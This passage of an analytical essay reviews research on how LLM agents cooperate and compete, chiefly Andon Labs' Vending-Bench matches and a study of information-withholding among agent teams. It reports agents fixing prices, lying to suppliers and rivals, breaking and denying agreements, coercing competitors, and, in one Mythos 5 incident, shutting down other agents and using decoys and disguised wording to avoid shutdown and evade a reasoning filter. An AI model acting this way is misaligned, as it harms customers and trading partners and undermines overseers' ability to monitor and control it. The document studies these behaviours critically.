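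There are two problems with reading any of this as self-recognition. The prompts that Long and Teplica quote name the opponent but don't tell the model its own name, so a model that misidentifies itself wouldn't identify the opponent as a copy. Sonnet 4 once reasoned that an opponent called "Claude Sonnet 4" must be "another AI", without mentioning that the name was its own. The experiments also included no comparison in which the opponent had a different model's name, so some of the change might come from playing against any named model instead of an anonymous one.

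### Whether copies are natural allies

An agent has a better reason than favouritism to cooperate with a copy of itself. Two copies in the same situation will probably make the same choice, so an agent that sends its tip can expect the copy to send one too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reason this way by giving nine of them a prisoner's dilemma and a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player was.

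Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When shown a similarity score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the shift complete by 60–80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. The models reasoned mostly about their own payoff and showed little concern for the other player.

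The supplier tips from earlier are an example. Under individual scoring, let *s* be the chance that the partner makes the same choice as the agent, and suppose the partner otherwise keeps its tip. Sending earns 900*s* − 300(1 − *s*) on average and keeping earns nothing, so sending is better when *s* is above 25%. If the partner instead does the opposite of the agent whenever they don't match, keeping earns the agent $1,200 when the partner sends, so sending is better only when *s* is above 62.5%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, the first more often.

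Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reject the reasoning on those grounds, and defected even at 100% similarity. Models are also bad at judging similarity, which is a more practical problem. When they compared their own reasoning with another model's, they consistently rated the two as highly similar. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to similarity scores that were random noise. A rival might get an agent to cooperate just by claiming to think like it.

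Copies can also fail together. In Anthropic's experiments with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time.

Copies of the same model can have opposed goals, because an agent's goal comes from its instructions. Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs. Over 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest and the losers gave up their assigned language. This was a good way to end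 the fight, but it meant the losers didn't do what their users had asked for.

The system card describes a similar conflict between agents that had not been given opposing instructions. Anthropic found this single case while monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5. Agents were solving maths problems, and a faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same folder, with shared files and a shared request limit. Many shut down the others in their folder and used disguised process names and decoys to try to avoid being shut down themselves. Some thought a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and stopping their work, so they disguised their vocabulary. The agents seem not to have known that they were fighting copies of themselves.

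This case shows that sharing a model isn't enough to make agents cooperate. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but Anthropic calls it very rare. Copies of a model are more promising partners when they know they are copies of each other and their instructions give them a common goal.

### Ways to check a partner

The simplest fix is for whoever sets up the teams to tell each agent who its teammate is. If agents have to find out for themselves, they need a signal that a rival can't easily imitate.

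Teammates can identify each other with a shared secret, a random phrase given to each pair before the run starts. To check another agent, an agent sends it a random number and asks for a code calculated from that number and the phrase. Asking for the phrase itself would be unsafe, because a rival could ask too and then use the answer. The calculation should also include the names of both agents, since a rival could otherwise forward the number to the real teammate and pass the reply off as its own. A correct code then shows that the other agent has the phrase or has help from one that does, but not that it has kept the phrase to itself.

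With a **signed identity**, the organiser gives each agent a digital certificate that others can check but can't forge. The certificate is only as reliable as the organiser's records, and it should name the agent's team instead of its model. A competitor's Claude agent could truthfully carry a certificate that said "Claude". Del Giudice and colleagues also recommend hiding model names from agents because the names cause factions.

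An agent can run **a small test exchange** by sending a minor tip and seeing whether it gets a useful one back. This needs no help from the organiser, but a patient rival can pass. For example, a rival might give up $10 by sharing an honest tip about a slow-selling snack, then gain a supplier price worth $1,200. A rival that is mistaken about whose side it is on would also pass, without trying to deceive anyone.

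Keeping every exchange small is safer. If the $1,200 tip consists of ten equally valuable prices, one per product, an agent can send one at a time and wait for something in return. If a rival takes the first price and gives nothing back, the lead shifts by $150 instead of $1,500.

An agent can also compare what several others tell it. Anthropic tested this with a listener that relied on four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Their reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the liar lied more often, Sonnet models' decisions fell to about 62% accuracy, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. The method would be harder to use in the February matches, where two of an agent's three possible sources were rivals.

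None of these checks proves that a teammate will help, because an agent with the right phrase and a valid certificate can still free-ride. A test exchange comes closest to measuring willingness to help, but an agent that returns a small favour may still keep its best supplier to itself.

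## The same market with every agent for itself

Most Arena matches have individual scoring and no teams, so every other agent is a rival and mistaken identity can't explain a bad deal. The agents still made each other cooperative offers. Many were proposals to fix prices, and the responses ranged from accepting and then undercutting to refusing about thirty times. Other offers, such as supplier tips and wholesale stock, looked helpful but mainly benefited the agent that made them.

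### Opus 4.6's offers to its rivals

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. The business magazine Inc. printed part of an email in which Opus 4.6 invited a rival to join a price cartel, a group of sellers who agree on prices. Opus 4.6 wrote that it and GPT-5.2 were settling on $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3.00 for water, and asked the rival to match those prices. The price of water rose to $3. Opus 4.6 then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!", according to the technology news site Futurism.

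It also deliberately sent rivals to expensive suppliers while keeping its own cheap ones secret. Several simulated months later, it denied having done this.

A seller can earn more by giving its rivals a false supplier tip than by agreeing on a price with them. Suppose three sellers each pay $1.50 for a bottle of water, and customers buy 90 bottles a day from whichever machine is cheapest. If one seller persuades the other two to switch to a supplier that charges $1.80, it can charge $1.79, sell all 90 bottles and earn $26.10 a day. The others can't match or undercut that price without losing money on every bottle. If all three instead agreed to charge $2.15 and split the sales evenly, the same seller would earn only $19.50 a day and would have to trust the other two to keep to the agreement. But the lie fails if the rivals keep asking other wholesalers for quotes.

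Opus 4.6 also sold KitKats and Snickers to desperate rivals at a considerable markup. This was opportunistic, but it may have helped the rivals too. If a bar costs 80 cents wholesale, Opus 4.6 sells it to a rival for $1.20 and the rival resells it for $2.00, Opus 4.6 makes 40 cents, the rival makes 80 cents and a customer gets a bar from a machine that might otherwise have been empty.

Such sales become more dangerous when the buyer has no other source. *Andon Labs*, a web page summarising part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an early version of the model made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supply, then threatened to cut off that supply to dictate the competitor's prices.

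### GPT-5.5's win over Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 negotiated much as Opus 4.6 had, inventing quotes from other suppliers to get a discount, while GPT-5.5 cited real prices. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and Opus 4.7 refunded none, but GPT-5.5 still made more money in the Arena.

GPT-5.5's win is good evidence that an agent doesn't need to deceive its suppliers or cheat its customers out of refunds to win this market. It is weaker evidence that an agent can do well without fixing prices, because Andon Labs also found GPT-5.5 taking part in price cartels.

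### Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 in May and found no deception. The model still fixed prices, but less often than its recent predecessors. In one run, it considered whether an offer was collusion and whether another agent might report it. It decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, accepted the offer and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. To enforce its agreements, Opus 4.8 often threatened a price war when an agent charged less than the agreed price. In one case, it reasoned that it and its partner had the deeper reserves.

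Andon Labs noticed that when Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences. It once turned down a deal because colluding was risky and "probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on the grounds that integrity mattered more than a short-term gain. An agent that refuses for Opus 4.8's reasons might well accept such a deal once it had evidence that nobody enforced the rules.

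In June, Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five runs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted these proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 earned the least of the three.

In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered offering it to a rival as "market stabilization". It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock, as the early Mythos Preview had done. Yet it wouldn't commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm.

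To get more data, Andon Labs ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would still appear about 10% of the time, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Fable 5 also wrote about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but even after allowing for the extra email, it wrote about coordination more than twice as often as Opus 4.8.

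### The July price floor

The July match was between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. They knew they were writing to other AI agents, but not which models. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, Sol proposed the first price agreement, under which nobody would sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. A bottle cost $1.50 to buy, and Sol argued that everyone would profit. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

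The table uses the real prices with an invented demand of 90 bottles a day. Customers always buy from the cheapest machine and split equally between machines that charge the same.

| Prices | The first seller to cut earns | Each of the other two earns | Customers pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $19.50 (nobody has cut) | $19.50 | $193.50 |
| One charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 | $192.60 |
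| All three charge $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.20 | $192.60 |
| All three charge $1.51 after a price war | $0.30 | $0.30 | $135.90 |

A seller that cuts its price by one cent nearly triples its income and takes everything the other two would have earned. Customers save a total of 90 cents a day. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each seller does best by breaking the agreement, whether the others keep to $2.15 or drop to $2.14.

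Opus 5 matched Sol's price the next day, but with these figures matching is a weak punishment. Sol gains an extra $38.10 on the day it undercuts, and afterwards earns only 30 cents a day less than it would have under the agreement. It would take 127 days of matched prices to cancel that gain.

A price war is a much stronger threat. Each seller can gain by going a cent below the others until the price reaches $1.51, where a further cut would leave no profit. Every seller then earns $19.20 a day less than under the agreement, so two days would cancel the undercutter's gain. The price war would hurt the sellers punishing the undercutter just as much, which is why Opus 4.8's point about deep reserves mattered.

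Opus 5 had accused Sol of manipulation but didn't report Sol. When Opus 5 matched the price, Sol complained to the market's management and asked it to intervene, fine Opus 5 or disqualify it. Sol was demanding a penalty for breaking an agreement that Sol itself had broken first. Management never acted, and every complaint got the same automatic reply, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) quotes: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon."

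Even occasional enforcement might have changed the agents' incentives. In the table, each seller earns $19.20 a day more under the agreement than in a price war. If management had a 5% chance each day of catching a cartel, a fine above $384 would make joining it unprofitable on average.

### Eleven broken agreements

Andon Labs ran the July match six times, and Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in every run. It broke 11 agreements with its competitors across the six runs, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

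We can't tell from these counts which model was least likely to keep an agreement, because a model that makes more agreements has more of them to break. If Opus 5 had made 22 agreements and Sol only two, Opus 5 would have kept half of its agreements and Sol none.

According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, Opus 5 broke an agreement with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi K3. In the invented market above, a seller that kept to $2.15 while the others charged $2.14 would earn nothing on that drink and lose $136.50 in a week. Another time, Opus 5 offered to end a price war while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting on its most profitable products. A partner that checked only a few prices might not have noticed.

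Opus 5 rejected one price floor because it might violate the Sherman Act, the American law against cartels. But it also proposed that each agent sell different products, although dividing up a market can violate the same law. Without being asked, it started a wholesale business. It offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices and threatened a price war if they refused.

Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Several reports of the match also mention $11,182, which is Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone, though TechRepublic presents it as the result of competition.

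Opus 5 saved very little by ignoring customers who deserved refunds. It paid out $8.54 across the six runs, while Sol paid out $655 and still won. If both figures are totals, Opus 5 saved about $108 per run, or roughly 1.5% of its final balance. The effect of the broken agreements is harder to judge, because Kimi K3 may have been worse at buying and stocking, and one bad week on one drink wouldn't explain a gap of almost $4,000.

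### The September match

In September, Andon Labs ran four games between three newer models. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and averaged $10,530, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. None of the models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

This was a large change from Opus 5, which had colluded in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 colluded in none of its four. Even in so few games, if the two models had been equally inclined to collude, all six cases of collusion would have been Opus 5's by chance only one time in 210. But Opus 5 had faced a model that proposed a price floor itself, while Opus 5.5 faced two that didn't collude. A cartel needs at least two willing members, so Opus 5.5's rivals may explain part of the change.

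Opus 5.5 did lie to a supplier in a run without competitors. It was paying its existing supplier $1.35 per soda but told another that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked the first supplier for and failed to get. The second supplier matched the invented price, so the lie saved 35 cents per soda. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, which Andon Labs had not seen a GPT model do before. Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals.

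Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices. It probably misses some lies, but the false statements it counts are unlikely to be accidents.

All three models earned less in the Arena than alone, but Opus 5.5, which refused to collude, lost the smallest share, at 12%, against 25% for Grok 4.7 and 27% for GPT-6 Sol. Opus 5, which colluded in every game, had earned about 37% less in the July match than alone. Opus 5.5 did earn less than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone, but refusing to collude can't be the reason, because that test has no rivals to collude with. These comparisons are rough because each match had different rivals, but they give some reason to doubt that the cartels were very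 profitable, perhaps because the agents kept breaking them.

### Sharing and price-fixing

Telling a competitor about a cheap supplier and agreeing with that competitor on what to charge are both cooperation, and both can start with the same friendly email, but they have opposite effects on customers.

In the example of the false tip, one seller pays $1.50 a bottle, the other two pay $1.80, and the first seller charges $1.79. If the first seller told the others the truth about its supplier, all three could compete the price down to $1.51. Customers would save $25.20 a day, and the first seller's own income would fall from $26.10 to 30 cents. A price floor that raised the price from $1.51 to $2.15 would instead cost customers $57.60 a day, all of which would go to the sellers.

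A self-interested agent therefore has a reason to offer cooperation that harms customers and withhold cooperation that helps them. This fits what happened in Arena, where agents proposed price floors and Opus 4.6 kept its good suppliers to itself.

Wholesale trade between agents can give customers more choice, as when one agent sells stock to another that needs it. It can also be a way to fix prices, as when Opus 5 offered a discount on condition that the buyer followed its retail prices.

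Two agents that work for the same company have a legitimate reason to avoid undercutting each other, because a company that owns two vending machines can normally set both their prices without forming a cartel. Agents that work for competing companies have no such reason. An agent that mistakes a rival for a teammate, as agents often did in February's team matches, could therefore join a cartel without meaning to.

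An agent that agrees to a price floor and then undercuts it has deceived its partner, and other agents should be slower to trust it. But if the others respond by cutting their own prices, customers pay less. Opus 5's 11 broken agreements are therefore better evidence that it was an unreliable partner than that it harmed customers.

### What a simulated market can prove

Andon Labs published these results as warnings about what AI agents might do in real businesses. There are good objections to that reading, and Andon Labs accepts some of them.

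The matches had only five runs in June, six in July and four in September. Andon Labs cautions against reading too much into one evaluation, and Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regard Vending-Bench more as a source of individual observations than as a sound basis for ranking models by reliability. That seems right. A single run can show that Opus 4.6 is able to send a rival to an expensive supplier on purpose, because its messages contain the false tip and the later denial. Many more runs would be needed to measure how often it does this, or whether another model does it less.

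The instructions make profit the only measure of success. In the single-agent test, Andon Labs tells the agent it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". The instructions in the Mythos Preview test also included a warning that all but the most profitable agents would be shut down. A person given those instructions might also cut corners.

But the instructions can't explain why agents in the same match behaved so differently. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel Fable 5 proposed in June, while Opus 4.8 accepted some. The prompt could still make all the agents more aggressive than they would be in an ordinary job. TechRepublic mentions a separate test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. Running the Arena with "don't fix prices or lie to suppliers" added to the prompt would show how much of the misconduct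 comes from agents assuming it is allowed.

The hardest objection to answer is that the models often know they are in a simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes used this to justify fixing prices, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated too. If an agent believes that nobody is real, its lies may be weak evidence of how it would treat real people, just as most people don't think a poker player is dishonest for bluffing.

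Petersson replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can. He thinks dismissing the results because the market is artificial is therefore a mistake. This is a good reason to take the results seriously, but it doesn't show that the models would behave the same way in a real shop. The comparison with poker also has a weakness, because poker players have all agreed to a game that involves bluffing, while nobody told the Arena agents that lying was part of theirs.

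Knowing about the simulation can also make an agent behave better, so the effect could go in either direction. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a deal in case the simulation included a punishment. An agent like that could be more willing to fix prices in a real market where it thought nobody was checking.

Days before news sites covered the July match, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models in its own tests. TechFeed argues that this doesn't necessarily contradict the match result, because Anthropic used standard audits, while the Arena combines a profit motive, competitors and weak oversight. Opus 5 could be more honest than earlier models in most situations and still deceive rivals when it has money to gain and nobody intervenes.

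Observing agents in real markets would give better evidence. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent businesses and compete to make the most profit with real money. The 15 businesses listed in early December 2026 had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. Their names suggest they mostly sell different things, such as funeral programmes and translations. Agents with few customers and few products in common have little reason to agree on a price, so this test can't yet show whether they would form cartels outside a simulation.

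## Withholding information when helping costs nothing

An Arena agent that kept a good supplier secret was protecting its own sales. In the game that Yadav and colleagues designed, agents lose nothing by helping and every agent has instructions to maximise the group's revenue, yet some models left many of their teammates' requests unanswered. Others answered readily but were bad at asking for what they needed.

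### How the game works

Ten agents, all running on the same model, work for 20 rounds at an invented company. Between them they hold 100 pieces of business information, such as a department's budget or the sales data for one quarter. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces picked at random from the 100. An agent that starts with ten pieces holds, on average, 0.4 of the four pieces needed for a task, so almost every task requires information from other agents.

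The agents take turns in a random order. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit any task for which it has all four pieces, with no limit on any of these actions. A public directory lists who holds each piece. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, and a new task takes its place. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy.

Suppose agent 3 has the Department 3 budget, which agent 1 needs to finish a task. If agent 3 sends it, agent 1 earns $10,000 and agent 3 earns nothing. If agent 3 ignores the request, it still earns nothing, but the team earns $10,000 less. Unlike the sender of a supplier tip, agent 3 loses no sales by helping, so it has a reason to send the budget if it puts any weight on the team's total.

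An agent can also send a false value. The agent that uses it then loses half the revenue from its task, and the sender loses nothing.

To find the best possible result, Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple program that requests every missing piece from every agent that holds it, sends whatever others ask for and submits each task as soon as it can. A task takes two rounds, one to ask and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The program averaged 204 because tasks need fewer requests once the pieces have spread.

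### Unwilling or unable

Yadav and colleagues ran the game five times with each of eight models. A group can do badly because its agents don't send what others ask for, or because they fail to request the right pieces or submit their tasks on time. To separate these causes, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time.

In one version, the system made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them and submit finished tasks, so a poor result suggests that agents are withholding information. In the other, the system truthfully answered every request and the agents only had to ask and submit, so a poor result suggests that they can't do the job. The table gives each group's output as a share of the program's 204 tasks.

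| Model | Normal game | System makes the requests | System answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

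OpenAI's o3 is the clearest example of unwillingness to help. When the system answered its requests, o3 finished 95% of the possible tasks, so it knew how to ask and submit. When the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it finished only 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It finished 86% when it only had to answer requests, but 26% when it had to make them, even though the system always gave it what it asked for.

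Each task needs four pieces of information, so even partial withholding makes tasks much harder to finish. In the normal game, o3 answered about 60% of requests. If each of four requests has a 60% chance of an answer, an agent gets all four pieces only 13% of the time. Agents can ask again or try another holder, though, so the response rate alone doesn't determine how many tasks get finished. GPT-5-mini answered only 45% of requests and still finished more than twice as many tasks as o3.

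Yadav and colleagues' decision to group o3-mini with o3 is harder to accept. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and finished half of the possible tasks. When the system made the requests instead, o3-mini's output fell by two thirds. It answered only 77% of requests, and it submitted only 61% of the tasks it had all the pieces for, down from 95%. Withholding can't explain the drop in submissions. The system repeated its requests every round, and the number of them may have overwhelmed o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues write in their summary for general readers that many of the models "refused" to help, which describes o3 much better than o3-mini.

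### Whether stronger models cooperate more

The study's best-known finding is that capability didn't predict cooperation. Yadav and colleagues compared each model's output in the normal game with its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation was 0.16, close to zero. In their main example, o3 reached 17% of the best result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

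Eight models are too few to show whether stronger models cooperate more. The measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so stronger models could be considerably more or less cooperative. Output in the normal game also depends on both willingness to cooperate and ability. When the system made the requests, which is a better test of willingness, o3 scored 15% and o3-mini scored 17%, so the difference between them in the normal game almost disappeared.

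In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model half the information each for a puzzle, such as finding a path or putting items in order, and compared the pair's score with that of one copy that had all the information. Across 11 models and 32 puzzles, the loss from working as a pair shrank steadily as models became more capable. The weakest models succeeded roughly half as often in pairs as alone. Pairs that failed tended to invent facts and accept answers without checking them, and they often didn't ask each other specific questions or combine their two halves of the information.

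Most of those are failures of ability. Each pair in these puzzles also shares a single answer, so neither agent has a result of its own to protect. Stronger models may get better at working together without becoming more willing to help when agents have separate results. That would fit both studies, but it is a guess, because the only model they have in common is GPT-4.1-mini.

### What the agents wrote when they withheld

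Each agent was instructed to explain its strategy every round in a "private thoughts" field that the other agents couldn't see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's entries and 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

One o3 agent wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Another called a piece of sales data "a great bargaining chip". A GPT-5-mini agent proposed trading a piece of data for a department's budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro's entries, by contrast, described answering other agents' requests first "to build goodwill".

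The rules don't reward bargaining, because an agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. But in the first quotation o3 waits in order to "retain" a piece, which suggests it may have thought that sending the piece meant giving it up. The instructions call sending a "transfer" and don't say that the sender keeps a copy. An agent could discover this by noticing that the pieces it had sent were still on its own list, but one that didn't notice would have a sensible reason to trade. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the withholding was deliberate and didn't come from misunderstanding the goal, but an agent can understand the goal and still wrongly believe that it loses the pieces it sends.

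The search method is also rough, because it counts any use of the word "leverage", including harmless ones such as "leverage the data I have". This could inflate o3's figure, though probably not enough to explain the gap between 39% and zero. For o3-mini, the search supports the doubts about calling it unwilling, because only 0.1% of its entries matched. It wrote almost nothing about withholding even though it did much worse in these runs than in the separate ones in the table, finishing about 27 tasks per run instead of 103.

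### Explicit steps, rewards and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the normal game, one at a time:

- **Explicit steps.** They told the agents to request everything they needed, send what others asked for and submit as soon as they could.
- **A reward for sharing.** The sender earned $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. Sending the same piece to the same agent twice earned nothing extra.
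- **Hidden scores.** They removed the list of each agent's revenue, the public system messages and the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts.

The table shows the average number of tasks finished per run.

| Model | Normal game | Explicit steps | Reward for sharing | Hidden scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
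| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit steps help models that are unable to do the job and rewards help models that are unwilling. The claim about rewards fits o3, which nearly tripled its output with the reward. The claim about explicit steps is less convincing. GPT-5-mini doubled its output with them, although the automated tests had classed it as unwilling. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the clearest case of inability, improved by only a fifth and still finished barely a third of the possible tasks. One of the three steps is to send what others ask for, so the instructions address unwillingness as well as inability.

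The reward is also larger than it sounds, because a task worth $10,000 can need four pieces from other agents, bringing the bonuses to $4,000. It would still be worth paying for o3, whose groups earned about $344,000 from tasks in the normal game and $1 million with the reward. That leaves at least $600,000 after bonuses if agents sent only the pieces that finished tasks needed. GPT-5-mini's groups went from $787,000 to $1,373,000, but up to $549,000 of that would go to bonuses, leaving little improvement. The explicit steps raised its groups' revenue to $1,568,000 with only three added sentences. It therefore makes sense to try clear instructions first and pay for sharing only if they don't work.

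A different approach is to train models to share. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, had small open models play a game in which a team picks the best option from a table of ratings, and each agent sees only part of the table. The training rewards a message by how much it helps the others towards the right answer. From the ratings that each agent *i* has, a program calculates the probability *P<sub>i</sub>* it should give the correct option. The measure of how far the team is from the answer is

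Φ = −Σ log₂ *P<sub>i</sub>*

If a message raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates, Φ falls by one bit for each, so the message is worth two bits. The training gives no reward for repeating what everyone already knows or for lucky guesses, and it penalizes invented ratings. It rewards a request according to how much a truthful answer would be worth.

Chen and colleagues trained three models, which all improved on all seven collaboration tasks outside the training and disclosed more of their private information. The training game had no rivals, so a model could learn to share more without learning whom to share with.

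### Whether the agents thought they were competing

The instructions set a cooperative goal, but much of the setup resembles a contest. Each agent sees a "Revenue Board" that lists every agent's earnings, with its own marked "(YOU)". The instructions also warn that agents can alter the information they send. In a mid-game sample published by Yadav and colleagues, one agent answers a request with "What can you offer in exchange?", another promises to "trade generously", and a third warns that some agents are sending bad data. Once one agent proposes a trade, the others see the proposal in their messages and may assume that trading is the norm.

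A score alone can make some models competitive. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to choose between ways to split points with another model. In one version, a model could take 5 points and leave the other 7, or take 4 and leave it 1. The researchers then told the model that it was ahead or behind and let it change its choice. Some models gave up points of their own to reduce the other's advantage, while others took as many points as they could. This supports the objection only modestly, because the researchers told the models directly how they stood against one opponent, whereas the Revenue Board only lists figures.

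Hiding the scores tests the objection more directly, and the results are mixed. GPT-5-mini answered 58% of requests without the board, up from 45%, which is what we would expect if the board had made it competitive. But o3 answered 51%, down from 60%, and its gain in finished tasks was within the margin of error, so the board doesn't seem to be why o3 withheld information. GPT-4.1-mini more than doubled its output, but it answered requests at almost the same rate as before. Its rate of submitting tasks that were ready rose from 11% to 28%, and it may have just coped better with a shorter prompt.

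All of these tests kept the warning about altered information, which could make agents wary of using what others send them. In the normal game, o3 submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it had all four pieces, but it submitted all of them when the system answered its requests. A fairer test of willingness to share would remove the board, the warning and the word "transfer", and state plainly that the sender keeps its copy and loses nothing. If o3 still withheld information, the layout would be an unlikely explanation.

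### A lower bound on failure?

Yadav and colleagues describe their setting as a lower bound on cooperation failures. They expect real teams of agents to do worse, because agents in the setting lose nothing by communicating, face no limits on messages and have no conflicting incentives.

They also made it unusually easy to know what others need, because the directory shows who has each piece and agents ask for pieces by name. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) removes both aids. In one of its tasks, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a bridge leads to one town, that a tunnel leads to another, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to a hill. Each agent also has one fact of its own. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream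 is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, the four facts rule out both towns and leave only the hill, but nobody tells the agents that they know different things.

Across 15 models, groups of agents solved 30.1% of tasks in which each agent had only some of the facts, while a single agent with all the facts solved 80.7%. The agents had no rivals and no individual scores, so competition can't explain the gap. They could use a fact once somebody mentioned it, but they tended to settle on what everyone already knew without asking what else the others knew. Larger groups did worse, and giving the discussion a simple structure helped a lot.

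Anthropic found the same pattern with newer models in a similar test with two options. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of agents using its other models did so only 17–36% of the time. Those groups did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing because the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option.

This supports the claim that real teams face difficulties the zero-cost game left out, but the game also left out reasons to help that real teams can have. A company can judge its agents by their joint result, praise the ones that help or stop using the ones that don't. The study shows that such incentives matter, since o3 did much better with a reward for sharing. So the normal game isn't the most favourable setting, even among those Yadav and colleagues tried. Its results are a lower bound only for teams with the same vague instructions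 and nothing to gain from helping.

The eight models are also all from 2025, and newer ones might behave differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the maximum when it only had to answer requests, so choosing the right model can solve the problem without any reward.

### Larger teams and shared software

Yadav and colleagues also ran the game with 20 agents and report that most models became much less efficient at submitting tasks that were ready. This finding seems to be a mistake, because their 20-agent figures for this measure equal finished tasks divided by 400, the approximate maximum, and so aren't comparable with the 10-agent figures. Finished tasks changed less as a share of the best possible result. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% to 73% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 65% to 51%, while o3 rose slightly, from 17% to 18%. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model whose share fell by half or more.

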